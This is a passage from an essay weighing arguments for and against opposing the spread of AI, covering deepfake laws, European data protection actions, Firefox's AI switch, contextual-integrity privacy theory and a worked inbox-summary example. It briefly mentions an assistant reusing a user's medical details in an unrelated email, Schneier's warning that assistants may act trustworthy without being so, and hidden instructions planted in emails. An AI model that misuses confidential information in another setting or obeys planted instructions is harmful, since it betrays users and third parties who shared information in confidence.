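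These rulings do not block every law on political fakes. Requiring a short notice restricts speech much less than banning a video, and many states already require one. But most of the AI ads that researchers found in the 2026 midterms had no disclaimer, and disclaimers can be easy to miss. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) notes that the Republican deepfake of James Talarico was labeled "AI Generated" in tiny letters in the bottom corner.

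Some opponents of new rules argue that existing laws are enough. The Washington Examiner's *Prosecutors busted the Biden deepfake without an AI law. That's the point* uses the fake Biden phone call as its example. The case only partly supports this argument. The Federal Communications Commission imposed its fine under older telephone rules, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted the man responsible of all criminal charges.

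### What data protection authorities have achieved

European data protection law requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, and national authorities can order it to stop. At the end of March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority's opposition was conditional. It stated its terms, and ChatGPT returned about four weeks later, when OpenAI had met enough of them. The service now had an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

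Meta met similar resistance when it planned to train AI on Europeans' public posts. In June 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked Meta to wait. The complaints helped to win a pause of almost a year, clearer notices and a simpler objection form. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to block the training, and Meta went ahead.

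Meta's form also shows the weakness of opt-outs. Users had to hear about the plan, find the form and fill it in. An objection covered only their own posts, so Meta could still train on a friend's public post about them if the friend had not objected.

An authority also needs the power to enforce its conclusions, which Canada's privacy commissioner lacked in the Grok case.

### Firefox's switch and other defaults

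Mozilla, the non-profit-owned maker of the Firefox browser, added AI controls after many users objected to its plans. In December 2025, its new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, had announced that Firefox would become a "modern AI browser". A Firefox developer responded to the objections by saying that the browser would get a switch to disable all its AI features. Mozilla released the switch in February 2026 with Firefox 148.

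When a user turns on "Block AI enhancements", Firefox disables its existing AI features, stops advertising them and blocks future ones by default. Users can also control each feature separately, which is useful because the risks are very different. Firefox translates web pages on the user's own computer, while its sidebar connects to chatbots on other companies' servers. Someone worried about privacy could sensibly keep translation and block the chatbots.

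The switch is much better than a separate setting for every feature, and it also covers future features. But it applies only to what Mozilla builds into the browser. It doesn't remove the AI summary from a Google search page or stop a friend's email service from reading a message. It is also an opt-out, so people who don't know about it get whatever Mozilla turns on.

An opt-in default avoids that problem, and companies can offer one when they have to. Google leaves Gmail's smart features off by default in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan, but on in the United States. Microsoft made Recall opt-in within weeks of criticism of its first version.

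## Moral arguments for and against opposing the spread

Two people could agree that the risks are about as large as the evidence suggests and still disagree about whether to oppose AI. They might disagree, for example, about whether it is acceptable for a company to process a letter that its writer meant only for a friend, which no experiment can settle.

### Adding up harms and benefits

One way to decide whether to oppose the spread of AI is to weigh its harms against its benefits. Only the harm AI adds should count, because removing an AI generator doesn't protect people whom a forger would have misled with an old photo anyway. *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* makes a similar argument about trust. It argues that people had good reason to doubt pictures and written reports long before AI, so deepfakes return them to a familiar situation, "a decidedly old turn".

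Counting only the harm that would not have happened without AI suits questions about policy better than questions about blame. A thief who takes a bicycle that someone else would have stolen an hour later has still wronged its owner. Likewise, the existence of photo editing doesn't excuse anyone who used Grok to digitally undress a stranger.

AI-generated media also has benefits. *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (de Ruiter, 2021) describes software that gives a voice to people who can't speak because of illnesses such as ALS. A documentary gave artificial faces to LGBT people persecuted in Russia so that they could testify without being recognised. A malaria campaign made David Beckham appear to speak nine languages, and a museum in Florida has an artificial Salvador Dalí greet its visitors. AI features in everyday software mostly save time.

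Benefits, like harms, should count only if AI adds them. Film-makers could already hide a witness in shadow, so what AI added to the documentary was a face whose expressions viewers could follow. That benefit still matters more than a lifelike recreation of Dalí.

The main objection to adding up benefits and harms is that the people who benefit are often not the people who are harmed. Suppose an image-editing button amuses ten million people for a minute each and humiliates a thousand others. Someone who considers only the total would have to approve of the button if the amusement were great enough. Most people would say that no amount of amusement for strangers justifies humiliating those thousand people.

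Harm to bystanders doesn't always justify opposing a technology. Cars kill people who don't drive, but pedestrians also benefit from ambulances and deliveries. When strangers use an image editor to undress a woman in a photo, she gets no comparable benefit from that function. Harm to bystanders is therefore a strong objection to the function, but a much weaker one to image generators in general, which she may use herself.

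### Acting before there is proof

Gary Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, accuses the leading AI companies of doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous" without the public's consent. His worries go well beyond fakes and email, as he cites AI researchers who admit they don't know how to control much more powerful systems. But the same reasoning, that people shouldn't wait for proof before acting if a harm can't be undone, could apply to fakes and email too.

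An example with invented numbers illustrates why it matters whether a harm can be undone. Suppose a new model would bring 2 units of benefit a year for ten years, with a 10% chance that it would also do 10 units of harm a year. A year of testing would show whether it is harmful.

- If nobody can recall the model, releasing it now has an expected value of 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 10. Testing first gives 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.
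- If the maker can withdraw a harmful model after a year, releasing it now gives 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (2 − 10) = 17.2, which is better than testing first.

Precaution is therefore a more persuasive argument against releasing an open-weight model than against a service like Sora 2, which OpenAI could shut down. It also applies to some privacy risks, because nobody can make a leaked diagnosis secret again. But the example assumes that testing would reveal the danger. A year of laboratory tests might show that a model produces convincing fakes, but not whether people will stop trusting video.

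Delay can do irreversible harm too. ALS often kills within a few years, so someone losing their speech may not live to use a voice tool that regulators hold back for further study. A rule against anything that might do permanent harm would forbid both releasing the tool and delaying it, so a useful rule has to require some evidence that the danger is likely or severe.

Opposition can't recall models that people have already downloaded, including the one that made the hardest fakes in DF26. It could still stop the next release, but that would prevent only the harm the new model would add beyond what available models can already do, and that added harm may be small.

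### Reading a letter without leaking it

If a postman opened a letter, read it, resealed it and told no one, most people would say that he wronged the writer and the recipient, even if neither found out. The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum set out a theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that can explain why.

In this theory, privacy doesn't mean secrecy. It means that information moves in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each movement of information by five features:

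- who sends it
- who receives it
- whom it is about
- what kind of information it is
- on what condition it moves, such as in confidence, with consent or because the law requires it

A postman who reads a letter makes himself a recipient of something he should only have carried. Other changes in how information is shared are less obvious. People on a street can normally see who is looking at them, but they can't see who is watching through a street camera. The camera changes the conditions under which they are seen, although its owner may say that nothing has changed because the street is public.

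Nissenbaum presumes that established rules are right, but allows new practices to overturn them. She judges a practice by whose interests it serves, whether it respects values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it serves the purpose of its setting. Patients who fear that their doctor will pass on what they say may lie or stay away, so confidentiality supports medical care as well as protecting the patient. But a doctor may report an infectious disease against a patient's wishes, because preventing its spread is also a purpose of medicine.

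Consent is one possible condition, but often a weak one. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that people can't understand every relevant fact when a website asks them to agree. Clearer privacy policies would not solve this, so she wants rules on what websites may collect and with whom they may share it.

AI assistants make it easy to move information from one setting to another. In an example from *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), someone tells an assistant about a medical problem to get health advice, and the assistant later draws on it when drafting an email to a colleague. The assistant obtained the information legitimately but used it in the wrong setting.

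A single privacy tool is unlikely to prevent this. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that people use the same chatbot for grammar, law and medicine. They examined 11 tools that protect what people type into chatbots and found that none was designed for a particular setting.

### The friend who never agreed

Companies that analyse email can also learn about people who aren't their customers. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) examines a proposed EU law that was never adopted. In one of its examples, Alice and Bob both let their email provider analyse their mail for targeted marketing. Alice then sends Bob a message full of details about Carol, and the provider learns a lot about Carol without her consent.

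The study recommends requiring consent from everyone in a conversation before a provider analyses it for its own purposes. It also recommends protecting people who are mentioned in the conversation but don't take part in it.

A consent rule applied to everything would be absurd, however, because Alice would need Bob's permission to search her own inbox for his emails about a birthday. The study therefore proposes a "household exception" for services that users request for their own purposes. European data protection authorities suggested that such an exception cover virtual assistants if the user explicitly asked for them. Under that standard, Alice could request a summary of Bob's email without consulting him, but the provider couldn't rely on the exception to produce a summary she hadn't requested.

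In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis warns that Nissenbaum's theory would help companies if courts adopted it. A court would judge a new technology by comparing it to an older practice, and there may be several that resemble it. An AI summary looks acceptable if the model is compared to a secretary who opens the post at her employer's request, but unacceptable if it is compared to a postman who opens it. Companies can afford lawyers and experts to argue for the comparison that suits them.

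Diamantis admits that other theories of privacy may be worse. Nissenbaum now thinks that people can evaluate a practice without first finding an older one for comparison, but they still have to make contestable judgments about values. The five features are therefore more useful for identifying what an AI feature changes than for settling a lawsuit about it.

### Using someone's face

A deepfake can also wrong somebody without deceiving anyone. De Ruiter asks whether the person shown in a deepfake would object to it, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. She thinks the most distinctive wrong is to portray someone realistically in a way they would object to.

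Part of her argument comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody should treat another person merely as a means. But that applies to many kinds of mistreatment, so she adds the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that people don't simply have bodies but *are* their bodies. Others recognise us by our face and voice, so it is hard to dismiss a realistic fake as being about somebody else. A woman named Kate, whose face was in a fake sex video, said that "you desperately want to say, 'That's not me!'"

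On this view, a sexual deepfake wrongs the person it shows even if she is the only one who ever sees it. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, goes further and considers a deepfake that nobody except its maker could ever discover. He compares making it to trespassing in a house without damaging anything, because both usurp someone's authority, over their home or their image. He accepts that some readers will see only a sexual fantasy with better technology, and that he can't prove them wrong.

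De Ruiter calls deepfake technology "morally suspect" but not wrong in itself, since people can also use it with consent. Her argument supports banning nonconsensual sexual deepfakes but gives no reason to oppose AI-generated landscapes. Satire is a harder case for her argument, because politicians would object to most mockery, and a right to veto any realistic portrayal they dislike would let them suppress much of it. She leaves the exact scope of the right to future work.

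### The narrowest measure that works

A ban on all video generators would prevent both the sexual deepfakes and the artificial faces that protected the witnesses, while a rule requiring consent would prevent only the deepfakes. If both worked equally well against the abuse, the consent rule would be better because it takes less from people who have done nothing wrong.

Nissenbaum argues that her five features let regulators write precise rules instead of allowing all sharing or none. A rule for an AI assistant could limit who receives the data by keeping it on the device, exclude some kinds of information such as medical records, or change the condition for sharing by requiring the user to ask first.

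But a milder measure is a real alternative only if it works, and those tried so far have had mixed results. Some can also make people careless. Ganesh and colleagues warn that tools which remove names and other sensitive words from a message may create a false sense of security, because someone can often infer the missing details from the rest.

Critics also doubt that companies will keep their promises. Isaac Lyman's list of harms on Minimum Viable Blog includes the heading "AI platforms and engineers don't care about choice and consent". If this were literally true, negotiating conditions with companies would be pointless. But Microsoft changed Recall after criticism, and OpenAI met enough of Italy's demands to return there. X refused a Canadian demand that nobody could enforce, which is a better reason to make conditions enforceable than to give up on them.

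The security expert Bruce Schneier takes a similar view of AI assistants in *Personal AI Assistants and Privacy*, a 2024 post about Recall. He writes of a future assistant, "It will act trustworthy, but it will not be trustworthy," and he doesn't expect the market to fix this. He wants AI whose training and limits people understand, and publicly run AI as a counterweight to the companies. These conditions are demanding, but he doesn't ask people to reject assistants altogether.

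### Whether refusing has to change anything

Marcus wants a public boycott. Cecile says boycotts and similar efforts "might help" but won't solve the problem. Clubic adds that companies sell AI to other companies, so private customers may have little influence.

One person's refusal could still matter even if it will almost certainly change nothing. Suppose that a provider will switch off an AI feature by default for 50 million users once enough people have opted out. Nobody outside the company knows how many opt-outs that will take, and one more has a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive. On average, that opt-out then spares 50 users the default:

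50,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 50

(These numbers are invented, and the result would be zero if the provider ignores opt-outs.)

A second reason to refuse is to avoid taking part in a wrong, even if refusing wouldn't prevent it. Many people wouldn't buy a stolen bicycle for this reason, even if the thief could easily sell it to someone else. The reason is stronger the more closely a person is involved. Someone who asks Grok to undress a classmate in a photo commits the wrong, and someone who pays for a Grok subscription helps fund the company that allowed it. Someone who uses another company's model to translate a menu has very little to do with it.

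Refusal is also harder for some people than others. Sharon Freystaetter told The Verge that her computer science friends were "essentially mandated to use" AI, as Tangermann reports. It would be harsh to call them complicit if the alternative is losing their jobs.

A person can therefore reasonably refuse to use AI even if doing so changes nothing, but a campaign against its spread needs some chance of success because it asks other people to give something up.

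### An inbox summary that is on by default

Suppose Maria's email provider turns on AI summaries for all its users. Her brother Tom, who uses another service, emails her about his wife Ruth's cancer. A model on the provider's servers summarises the message, and only Maria sees the result. The provider promises not to train on her mail. Of the three, only Maria can turn the feature off.

| Feature of the exchange | Tom's email alone | With the default summary |
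|---|---|---|
| Sender | Tom | Tom |
| Recipient | Maria, through her provider | Maria, through her provider and its AI model |
| Subject | Ruth | Ruth |
| Kind of information | A diagnosis, in Tom's words | The same diagnosis, plus a model's account of it |
| Condition | In confidence | In confidence, but the model processes it unless Maria objects |

The provider already held the email, so the biggest change is that the model processes a confidential message without anyone asking it to.

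If summaries save Maria a minute a day, she gains about six hours a year. The added risk is probably small for most users, although it includes hidden instructions in emails from strangers. Tom and Ruth bear part of that risk but save no time. If Maria cares more about their privacy than about the time, she has good reason to refuse the feature. People campaigning to remove it altogether would also have to count the hours that other users would lose, whereas making it opt-in would only require those users to click once.

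**Precaution.** The provider can withdraw the summaries at any time, so there is little reason to forbid them until someone proves them safe. But a theft of Ruth's diagnosis could not be undone, and removing the diagnosis from a model trained on it might be very hard. Critics can reasonably demand that the provider keep its promise about training and let outsiders test the feature against hidden instructions before launch. This supports opposing the feature unless the provider meets those demands, but it does not support banning summaries.

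**Consent.** If Maria had asked for the summary, the household exception would cover Tom's email, much as it would if she searched her inbox for his name. It doesn't apply because she didn't ask. An opt-in default would fix this. Ruth would still have no say, but she had none when Tom wrote the email either.

Google already leaves Gmail's smart features off by default in much of Europe, so opt-in summaries are possible. The provider could also delete each summary after use and prevent the model from sending anything out. These narrow conditions are easier to defend than a campaign against AI in email, because people who want summaries could still have them.

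Maria can change one setting to stop the AI feature from processing Tom's emails in her account. Tom benefits whether or not the provider notices. If Maria is a lawyer or a therapist, she may owe this to the people who write to her in confidence. But her refusal doesn't protect people who write to the provider's other users, so anyone worried about them has reason to demand that the provider turn the feature off by default.

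Someone who opposes AI features in general would have to object even to a summary that Maria requests, her own computer produces and nobody else can see. They might argue that using it makes people more dependent on AI or encourages companies whose other products do harm. Those may be good arguments, but they have little to do with the privacy of Tom's email.
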